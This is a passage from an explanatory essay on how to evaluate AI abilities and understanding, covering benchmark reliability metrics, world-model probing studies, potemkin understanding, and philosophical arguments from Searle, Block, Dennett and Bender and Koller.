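Someone can also have a specific ability without the general one. If Kevin has memorised every vase that an auctioneer handles, he can spot forgeries there, but he couldn't do it anywhere else. A model that has memorised the answers to the questions a company's customers usually ask may serve the company well until a customer has a new problem. The company may care only about the specific ability, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model reasons needs evidence of the general one.

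The word "general" has two easily confused uses here. A general ability is one that does not depend on a particular occasion, and it can be very narrow, such as the ability to add two-digit numbers. A general capacity, such as understanding, covers a wide range of tasks. A calculator has the general ability to add but no general capacity of that kind.

### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, what they say on a given occasion. Tired or distracted people make grammatical mistakes without forgetting the grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued, according to *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), that their scores may not reflect their competence because testers give people and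 machines the tasks in different ways.

People who take part in an experiment may get instructions and practice questions, while a model often gets the test question with no preparation. *Agentic Large Language Models* also mentions language models that were not trained to answer questions. Such a model may fail a false belief task only because it does not reply in the required format. Researchers can instead give it a story in which someone moves Sally's ball from the basket to the box while she is away, followed by the words "Sally will look in the". If the model assigns a higher probability to "basket" than to "box", that is some evidence of an ability that the format had hidden.

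*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) shows that scores can overstate or understate a model's capacity for abstract reasoning. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. They presented the puzzles both as pictures and as text, with a number for each colour, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid.

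Given the puzzles as text, o3 solved 77.1% of them at its medium reasoning setting, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But the models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occurred least often, put their code numbers in order and take the second smallest. This fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer, but the code numbers were arbitrary, so the rule could easily fail if someone recoloured the puzzle.

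With pictures, o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles at the same setting. But a substantial share of the models' rules were the intended ones, even when the grids were wrong. Judging by the grids alone would therefore overstate the models' abstract reasoning on the text puzzles and understate it on the pictures.

These conclusions rely on the models' stated rules, which may not describe how the models solved the puzzles. Beger and colleagues did find that the rule and the grid matched in over 90% of the cases they examined, but they had to decide by hand which rules were the intended ones. They do not call Claude's rule a mistake, since it worked on the examples. The result is therefore evidence against humanlike abstraction, but not against the models' ability to find rules at all.

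The distinction can be misused, since an enthusiast can call every failure a slip in performance and a sceptic can deny that any success shows competence. If the enthusiast says what got in the way, researchers can test the excuse by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the score rises. In the picture puzzles, the models had trouble making out the size of the grid. When o3 could write and run Python programs, which the models often used to analyse the image, its score rose from 5.6% to 29.2%. Difficulty in reading the picture therefore explains part of the failure, though o3 still solved far fewer puzzles than when they were presented as text.

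### How "can" hides a rate

People who say a model "can" answer a question usually don't specify how often it does. Even a model with 97% accuracy has only about an 88.5% chance of being correct on all of four independent runs, and that chance falls with more runs.

| Correct on a single run | At least one of 4 correct | All 4 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
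| 97% | over 99.999% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | over 99.999% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

Which column matters depends on the use. A mathematician who can check every proof may be happy with a model that succeeds once in four attempts. Someone who gives a model a job with many steps needs every step to be right. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with a single-attempt accuracy of 96% to 98% can still fail most such jobs. At 97% per step, with no chance to correct mistakes, a model will fail most jobs with 23 or more steps.

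### Measuring the floor: Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* was designed to measure this gap on easy questions. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. Kelly and colleagues use several measures:

- *pass@1* is the rate of correct answers on a single attempt.
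- *pass@4* counts a prompt as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.
- *pass^4* counts a prompt as solved only if all four attempts are correct.
- *Family pass^4* applies the strict rule to a whole family, so all four attempts at all four prompts must be correct, 16 answers in total.
- *Family pass@4* is the lenient counterpart, for solving a family at least once.

The difference between the two family scores is the Family Reliability Gap.

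*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers sampled each prompt six times. The strict measure builds on one that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, which estimates the chance that four of the available attempts, chosen at random, would all be correct. If five of the six attempts are correct, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong one, so the prompt scores one third even though the model was right 83% of the time.

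The top five models' scores fell from 96–98% on single attempts (pass@1) to an average of 85.8% on family pass^4. All five scored 100% on family pass@4. The best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

These strict scores are higher than they would be if errors were independent. In that case, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. Astra did so 92.4% of the time, so its mistakes must cluster in certain families. This fits the breakdown of wrong answers across the models, of which 31% misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image and another 23% miscounted objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Saying that a model often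 miscounts objects in pictures therefore helps people predict where it will fail better than saying that it is unreliable.

The lenient scores are weaker evidence of ability than they may appear. Kelly and colleagues treat them as a measure of the capability ceiling, but a model can get a high lenient score partly by luck. If it can tell only that a picture contains three, four or five mugs and guesses among those numbers, it has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Even the model that scored 18.6% on the strict measure had a lenient score close to 100%. That doesn't show that the model was able to do nearly everything on the test and was merely inconsistent.

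People made mistakes too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters correctly answered each original question in the final set, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. That figure is comparable to the models' 96% to 98%, not their 85.8% on the strict measure. Before taking a model's strict score as proof that it lacks basic perception, we would need to know how people would do on 16 answers in a row.

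### Choosing questions that models had failed

The comparison with people is also lopsided because of how the researchers chose the questions. They started from social media posts about AI mistakes, identified 23 basic skills that the mistakes involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Most of the raters had answered each question in the final set correctly, and at least one model had got it wrong.

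Five models with four tries each had 20 chances to make a mistake. If every model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would have a 46% chance of getting through the filter. At 99.5%, that chance would be about 10%, and at 70% the question would be almost certain to get through. So the filter let in some questions that a model had missed by chance, but it was more likely to let in questions that models often got wrong.

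The filter may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so Google's and Anthropic's models had twice as many chances as OpenAI's to put a question on the test. If models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, this would have given OpenAI's models an advantage. OpenAI's models took the top two places on single attempts, but the scores alone can't show whether the filter contributed.

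None of this undermines the task denials that the test supports. A model that gets a question about coffee mugs wrong in two of six attempts does not answer it reliably, however the researchers found the question. The selection matters more for broad claims. Only four of the 136 families are about common sense and basic physics, and two are about cause and effect. Whatever models score on them, four families that researchers picked partly because models had failed them are a poor basis for saying whether models have common sense.

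Future versions may have the same bias. Until December 15, 2026, Google is running a competition with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. It expects to use winning entries in later versions of the exam. If each version consists of questions that the latest models have failed, scores could stay about the same across versions even as models get better at easy questions in general.

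## Understanding

Better questions and stricter scoring can show more exactly what a model can do, but the philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no such test could show that a computer program understands anything. At the time, researchers were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, and some people took such answers to show that the program understood the story.

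### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and the rulebook tells him which characters to send back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. He does not know that the sheets contain stories and questions, or that he is sending back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese.

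The argument has five steps:

1. To run a program is to manipulate symbols by rules that refer only to the symbols' shapes.
2. Searle could therefore run any program that answers questions in Chinese, by following its rules himself.
3. He would not understand Chinese by doing so.
4. If running a program were enough for understanding Chinese, Searle would understand Chinese when he ran it.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

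Because step 2 covers any program, the conclusion applies even to programs nobody has written yet. Searle later argued more briefly that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content. In his view, the symbols in the room mean something only to the people outside.

Searle claimed that nothing can understand just by running a program. He did not conclude that machines cannot think, since he regarded the brain as a machine and allowed that an artificial machine with the same relevant causal powers might understand.

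### The systems reply and the robot reply

The systems reply rejects step 4. On this view, Searle is only one part of the room, as a processor is only one part of a computer. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of Searle, rulebook and scratch paper, so the fact that Searle doesn't understand Chinese doesn't show that the system doesn't.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

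Defenders of the reply say that Searle might be wrong about what is going on in his own head. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can play games that the laptop's own operating system can't. In the same way, the memorised program might support an understanding of Chinese that the English-speaking Searle could not detect. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in this understanding is that the program gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. But he also assumes that he would know about any understanding the program produced in him, which his opponents deny.

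Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer in a box does not understand, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms so that its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected to hamburgers. Searle objected that adding a connection to the world concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He also argued that the connection doesn't help, because he could sit in a room inside the robot. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the arms, but they would all be meaningless shapes to him.

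His second point is again open to the systems reply, because it infers what the whole robot understands from what one part knows. The disagreement between Searle and the robot reply affects what evidence is relevant. If the robot reply is right, cameras and arms could supply something that a model trained only on text may lack, whereas Searle's view implies that they could not.

A more recent objection is that Searle's room no longer resembles the machines people apply it to. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the story persuades people because it pictures a fixed rulebook that somebody wrote, in which the symbols for "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relationship. Language models learn from data, and training gives related words related positions in the network. Kim claims only that Searle's conclusion needs new support when people apply it to such systems, not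 that it is false.

A defender of Searle could update his thought experiment by imagining someone who prints out a language model's parameters and does the arithmetic by hand. For a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, at one multiplication per second, producing a single token would take about 48 years. The person doing the arithmetic would not understand the text that came out. It is less clear whether anyone should trust their intuitions about what such a vast calculation understands as a whole.

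### What the argument implies for testing

If Searle's argument is sound, no experiment could show that a program understands. Behavioural tests could not, because the room is stipulated to give the same answers as a native speaker. Looking inside the program would not help either, because Searle could carry out by hand whatever steps researchers found there and still know no Chinese.

Searle's argument seems to threaten our knowledge of other people, since we judge what they understand by their behaviour too. Searle replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how we know that others have it. We also know that other people have brains like ours. We have no such evidence for a program, so someone who accepts Searle's view has no way to test whether it understands.

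### Block's machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block reached a more modest conclusion in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine built to hold typed conversations of limited length, say an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into the hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but it only looks up replies, and the programmers did the thinking when they wrote them.

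Block's example shows that how a system produces its answers matters, as well as which answers it produces. It does not show that programs cannot understand, because a different program could give the same answers by working them out, and Block's argument leaves open whether that program would be intelligent. Searle's argument, if it worked, would show that neither program understands. Block also avoids the systems reply, because his verdict is about the whole machine and does not depend on what a person inside it would notice.

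Nobody could build the machine, because its table would be too large. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, the table would need a separate reply for every sequence of remarks, or about 10³⁰ entries for a conversation of ten remarks. At 27 remarks, it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A long, unrestricted conversation is therefore good evidence that a real machine is doing something other than looking up whole conversations, though Block is right that the conversation alone does not make it intelligent. Success on a fixed benchmark does not provide the same evidence, because a table of a few hundred answers is easy to build or memorise.

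### Four things that understanding might depend on

Chen and colleagues think that any account of understanding should explain what, if anything, is wrong with a look-up table. Their framework has two core accounts. On a model-based account, a system understands something because of its internal workings, such as a representation of how that thing's parts depend on one another. On an ability-based account, it understands because of what it can do. People can combine the two, or add a requirement about the system's history or experience.

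Their two programs for predicting falls, the look-up table that scored 83% and the equation that scored 76%, rank differently depending on the account.

| What understanding depends on | Which program understands falling objects better |
|---|---|
| What the system has inside | The equation, which represents how distance depends on time |
| What the system can do | The table on the original test, but the equation on times that are not in the table |
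| Also its history | Unclear without knowing where the entries and the equation came from |
| Also its experience | No ranking, as nothing suggests that either program has any |

The model-based verdict is the simplest, but the equation leaves out air resistance, so it is not strictly true of any ordinary fall on Earth. Philosophers disagree about whether a false but useful model can amount to understanding.

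The ability-based verdict depends on which questions are in the test. For a fall of two and a half seconds, the equation gives 30.6 metres, while a table with entries only for whole seconds gives no answer. Suppose the table keeps its 83% accuracy on times it contains and gets all others wrong, while the equation gets 76% right on both kinds of question. If one question in ten is about a new time, the table's score drops to about 75%, below the equation's. Someone has to decide how many new times the test should include, because the scores don't determine this.

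In another example from Chen and colleagues, an image classifier labels a picture "class 949". On a historical view, this is a judgment about strawberries because the training pictures with that label were of strawberries. Similarly, a table of measurements from real falls is directly linked to those falls, though perhaps not to gravity in general. Some philosophers argue that language models can refer to strawberries because the people who wrote their training text had come across them. Critics say that referring to something requires senses or an intention to communicate.

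A requirement about experience is the hardest to test, because there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. People apply this requirement in ordinary life. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that her daughter hasn't experienced it, even if she knows the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that this requirement may explain some of the Chinese Room's appeal, because answering in Chinese would feel very different to a Chinese speaker than to the man with the rulebook.

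Both core accounts leave a gap between the evidence and the conclusion that a system understands. Good performance on some tasks does not show how far the ability extends, and an internal model may have no effect on behaviour. If someone kept misapplying Newton's law of gravitation, we might hesitate to say they understood it, even if scientists found the law encoded in their brain.

### A network that learned the Othello board

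In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for an internal model of this kind in a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the discs they trap. They trained a small network to predict the next move in written records of games, without giving it the rules or showing it the board.

The network was trained on computer-generated games of random legal moves, and afterwards its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another copy, trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

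They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activity inside the first. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. If the probe were powerful enough to compute the board state by itself, it should have done better on the untrained network too.

The network could still have contained this information without using it. To check, the researchers altered the network's activity so that one disc appeared to have changed colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. On a model-based account, this is evidence for understanding, because the network represented the board and used that representation. On an ability-based account, the near-perfect legal play was already enough for a narrow kind of understanding, though a network can follow the rules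 of Othello without playing it well.

Later researchers qualified the result. Linear probes, the simplest kind, had done badly at predicting the colour of each disc. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that they worked well at predicting whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. The network had encoded discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. A failed probe may therefore show only that the researchers looked for the wrong thing.

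The training data also mattered. Li's group had trained one network on championship games and another on computer-generated ones. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both again in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The two looked similar on the usual measures, but the championship network often failed to treat openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the championship network failed immediately, while the other kept playing almost perfectly.

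These networks were trained only on Othello, but researchers have since used similar methods on general language models. Kim describes work from 2024 that found the locations of places and the dates of events encoded in Meta's Llama-2 models, which were trained only on text. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a 2025 study that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handled the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested disturbed vision. The symptoms had activated a representation in the model of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that the question did not name. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fitted an alternative diagnosis. This is good evidence about how the model, which is now old, reached one answer,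 but weaker evidence about how it handles other medical questions.

### Taxi routes and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues thought people were too ready to credit a network with a model of the world because it makes legal moves. Their example was a version of Connect 4 in which players fill a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

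They proposed a stricter test, called compression, based on the idea that how you reached a place should not affect where you can go next. If two routes end at the same intersection, a network with an accurate map should allow the same onward journeys from both. A second test, called distinction, checks whether the network can tell apart two routes that end in different places.

To test this, they turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of turns, such as "north, north-east, east". Each list began with a starting point and a destination. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate networks on the shortest routes, on a noisier version of these routes, and on random walks through the city. Nearly all the turns that the networks predicted were legal. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest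 route 97% of the time.

On the compression test, this network scored 10% and the one trained on random walks scored 50%. The researchers then tried to draw the map the random-walk network seemed to be using. They took its routes between 6,400 pairs of places and added streets only where the routes required them. The resulting map had streets that faced in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

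This conclusion about the networks' internals was inferred from their outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and found a good map. From that activity, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they edited the activity so that the taxi seemed to be at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. In 93% of trials, the network then output the turn that would have been right from there. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time with random edits.

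Beckmann and colleagues traced the mistakes to the network losing track of its position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the correct intersection is weak, a wrong one can override it. This happened mostly on journeys unlike those in training, which started a median of nine moves from their destination, compared with 32 for the test rides. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of test rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a test with forced detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so weak signals at that point in the network do not explain all the failures.

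Their defence does not cover the network trained on shortest routes. The detour results below come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two rows come from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
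| Valid routes, random detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections identifiable with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection correctly recovered from the network's activity | 23.5% | 89.2% |

A passenger on an ordinary trip would have preferred the network trained on shortest routes, but it shows little sign of a map and failed as soon as the taxi had to leave the network's route. Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about this network.

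The random-walk network is a harder case. On a model-based account, it has much of what understanding Manhattan requires. On an ability-based account, its understanding is limited, because it gets lost on long journeys. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, by two of the researchers who defended the network, proposes two measures for such cases. Depth is how accurate and general a system's internal machinery is, and hold is how reliably that machinery controls what the system does. The random-walk network would then have fairly deep understanding with a weak hold on unfamiliar journeys. Someone could agree about the network's map and its errors and still deny that it understands Manhattan, just as they might deny that a person who keeps misapplying Newton's law understands it.

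In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces acting on the planets, it did not apply Newton's laws. In this respect it was more like the look-up table for falling objects than the equation, although it could predict orbits it had never seen. They also found that such networks tend to treat situations alike when the same next moves are legal. Beckmann and colleagues saw this in the taxi network as well, and argue that it is partly useful, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still make a legal turn.

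Researchers have applied the stricter tests to general language models only on a small scale. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 21% on compression, which measures whether a model accepts the same further clues after two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible. Newer models may do better, and the test would be easy to repeat.

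### Right definitions and wrong examples

A pupil may pass an exam without understanding the subject, but *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that we can often judge how far to rely on someone by asking them to explain a principle, consider what would happen if something were different, or handle a difficult case. This is quicker than watching them work for a year. It assumes that people who can do these things usually have a mental model that will help them with other cases.

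*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a few well-chosen questions can test a language model's understanding as they can a person's. They work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if nobody with a human misunderstanding could answer all of them correctly. A model might misunderstand haiku in some way that no person does, so it could pass the keystone and still go wrong elsewhere. The paper calls such cases potemkins, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

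In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a line of such a poem, it paired "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it said they do not.

The full study covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how the models used the concepts they had defined correctly:

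- When producing an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time.
- When editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, they also failed 40% of the time.
- When judging whether something was an example, they had a failure score of 0.55. The researchers doubled the error rate here so that guessing would score 1, which means that a little over a quarter of the answers were wrong.

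On an ability-based account, this is evidence that the models could define concepts better than they could use them. Mancoridis and colleagues went further and concluded that the models' representations of concepts were incoherent. They asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

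A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The study gave no measured results for people on the same tasks, only the researchers' judgement that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes they had collected. We therefore can't tell how much larger the gap between defining and applying concepts is in models, although the critic doubted that people would do as badly. The researchers had partly anticipated the point about definitions. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with a concept, its success on further examples improved only modestly.

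Another objection is that behaviour alone may not show what is happening inside a model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* points out that GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the error, so its apparent understanding was not entirely a facade. The model may have had no mechanism for applying the scheme, or it may have had one that other mechanisms overruled, and the poem would look the same either way. There is better evidence that a model can use separate mechanisms to explain a task and to do it. When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Researchers who traced the calculation found that one part of the network had instead estimated the size of the answer while another had worked out its last digit.

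### Testing newer models on several uses of one rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using 400 published grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. The models also had to use each puzzle's rule in five other ways: write a program that applies it, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

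The three models named above solved between 84% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles. Each of the five models in the study passed all five extra tasks on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles. Gemini and Claude did about equally well on the ordinary puzzles, but Gemini passed all five tasks on 58% of them and Claude on 38%.

Some of the fall is simple arithmetic, because a model with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tasks would pass all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect from real differences between the tasks, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had once passed every task. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given one task five times. Varying the task revealed more failures, but repetition alone would have revealed most of them.

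They also found that when a model had written a correct program and then made a mistake on another task, the mistake usually contradicted the program. On the published puzzles, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This is to be expected, since a correct program and a wrong answer must disagree unless the program has a flaw that the checks missed. But it shows that in most of these mistakes, the model had found the rule and failed to follow it, as GPT-4o did with its poem.

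The models may have seen the published puzzles in training, so the researchers wrote 50 new ones. No model passed all five tasks on more than 8% of these. But the models ran mostly at low reasoning settings, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The researchers checked that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way before accepting it, but again they did not report how often people could pass all five tasks.

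## Intentionality and intention

Critics who deny that a language model understands often add that it lacks intentionality. Philosophers use this word for the property of being about something. A belief about rain has it, and so does a sentence about rain. Intentionality is different from intention, which is an aim to do something or bring something about, such as the aim to buy an umbrella.

Intentionality, or being about something, doesn't require an intention. The belief that it rained in Paris yesterday is about Paris, but people can hold it without intending anything. Conversely, someone who hums loudly to annoy a neighbour acts with an intention, but the humming isn't about anything. The intention itself does have intentionality, because it is directed at the neighbour's annoyance. So whatever has intentions has states that are about something, but something with such states need not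 have intentions.

If nothing in a model is about anything, the model has no intentions either. But a model may intend nothing even if its words are about the world, so a critic who says that a model has no intentionality because it has no goals of its own has only given a reason to think it has no intentions.

### Original and derived intentionality

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because the shopper who wrote it meant milk. Searle called this derived intentionality, since the word gets its meaning from the shopper's mind. The shopper's thought about milk doesn't get its meaning from anyone else, so Searle called its intentionality original, or intrinsic. He distinguished both kinds from figures of speech. The word on the list really is about milk, whereas a gardener who says that the lawn is thirsty doesn't think the lawn wants anything.

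Searle believed that the symbols in a computer have only derived intentionality, which programmers and users supply. He used the Chinese Room to argue that no program could supply original intentionality. On this view, a model's sentence about milk, like the shopping list, is about milk only because people give it that meaning.

But it can be hard to say who supplies the meaning. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that refuses Lucie a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank could point to the system's training, which adjusted the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same network might have learned to predict people's favourite films. The bank could also point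 to how it uses the number.

These answers normally agree, but they would differ if the bank installed a film-guessing network by mistake and kept refusing mortgages because of its outputs. If use determines meaning, an output of 550 would be a worthless credit score, but if training does, it would be a guess about films that the bank mistook for a credit score. A language model's sentence could get its meaning from even more sources, including the people who wrote the training text, the developers and the user, none of whom had that particular sentence in mind.

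Dennett denied that anything, whether a person or a machine, has original intentionality. In a 1987 essay, he described an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. If it accepts a foreign coin of the same size and weight, it has made a mistake. But if someone ships the machine to Panama, its new owner can use it to accept quarter-balboas, which work in it just as well. Accepting a quarter-balboa is then correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

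Most people would agree that what the machine's states are about depends on its owner's purposes. Dennett argued that the same is true of animals and people, with natural selection in place of the owner. When a frog snaps at a dark speck, the state of its brain is about flies only because catching flies helped its ancestors survive. He also imagined someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the 25th century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot's goals derive from the sleeper's. But Dennett, borrowing an idea from the biologist Richard Dawkins, said that people are survival machines for their genes, so their goals are derived too. If people still have real beliefs, we have no reason to deny that a machine has them just because its states are derived.

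Defenders of the distinction can answer that natural selection has no thoughts or purposes, so human thoughts don't get their meaning from another mind. The dispute then depends on whether a mindless process can determine what a state is about. If selection can, perhaps training can too, since training also keeps changes that work. Even then, a model's states might be about different things from ours. Evolution favored frogs that caught flies, while the basic training of a language model rewards it for predicting text about flies.

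### The intentional stance

Dennett thought it more useful to ask how we predict what a system will do. Nobody could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the electrical currents in the computer, and few people could do so by reading its code. But a player who assumes that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen can often guess that it will move the queen. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes his view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

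List points out that this seems to make agency depend on the observer. He instead asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. An AI system could qualify even though it is only a computer, because people consist of cells that have no minds of their own. List also holds that an agent controls its actions only if its beliefs and desires make a difference to what it does. Researchers can check this. If a model took an action because it "believed" a file was missing, it should act differently when it "believes" the file is there.

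To be justified, the stance must also predict more than a simpler description would. An engineer who has a thermostat's wiring diagram learns nothing more from being told that it "wants the room to be at 20 degrees". But nobody can work out a language model's next sentence from its billions of parameters, so attributing goals and beliefs to it is often the only practical way to predict what it will do. Searle could reply that this is a fact about our limitations, not about the model.

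People also adopt the stance too readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) shows this with examples from psychology. In a classic experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and circles, and the viewers described chases, fights and escapes. Grammar may encourage the habit, because the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts ChatGPT in the position of a speaker.

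According to Freire and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with large language models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more persistent impression might be a stronger ELIZA effect. The impression is therefore weak evidence either way. Accurate predictions of what a model does are better evidence, particularly if people made them before seeing the result.

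Researchers have recently disagreed mostly about how much such predictions establish. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues the goals people set for it with some independence. The term doesn't imply human-like intentions or moral responsibility, which they treat as needing separate evidence. List, by contrast, would count a system as an intentional agent if that were the best way to explain its behaviour. They could therefore agree about everything an AI system did and still disagree about whether it intended to do it.

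### The octopus argument

A model may talk about the world as an agent would without having learned what its words mean. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

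For a while, A notices nothing. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus answers with the kind of praise B used to give. But it has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out of a pile of objects. Then an angry bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus does not know what to suggest.

The argument behind the story goes roughly like this:

1. A language model's training data consists only of form, meaning the marks or sounds of a language.
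2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate.
3. Nothing can learn a relation between two kinds of thing from examples of only one kind.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

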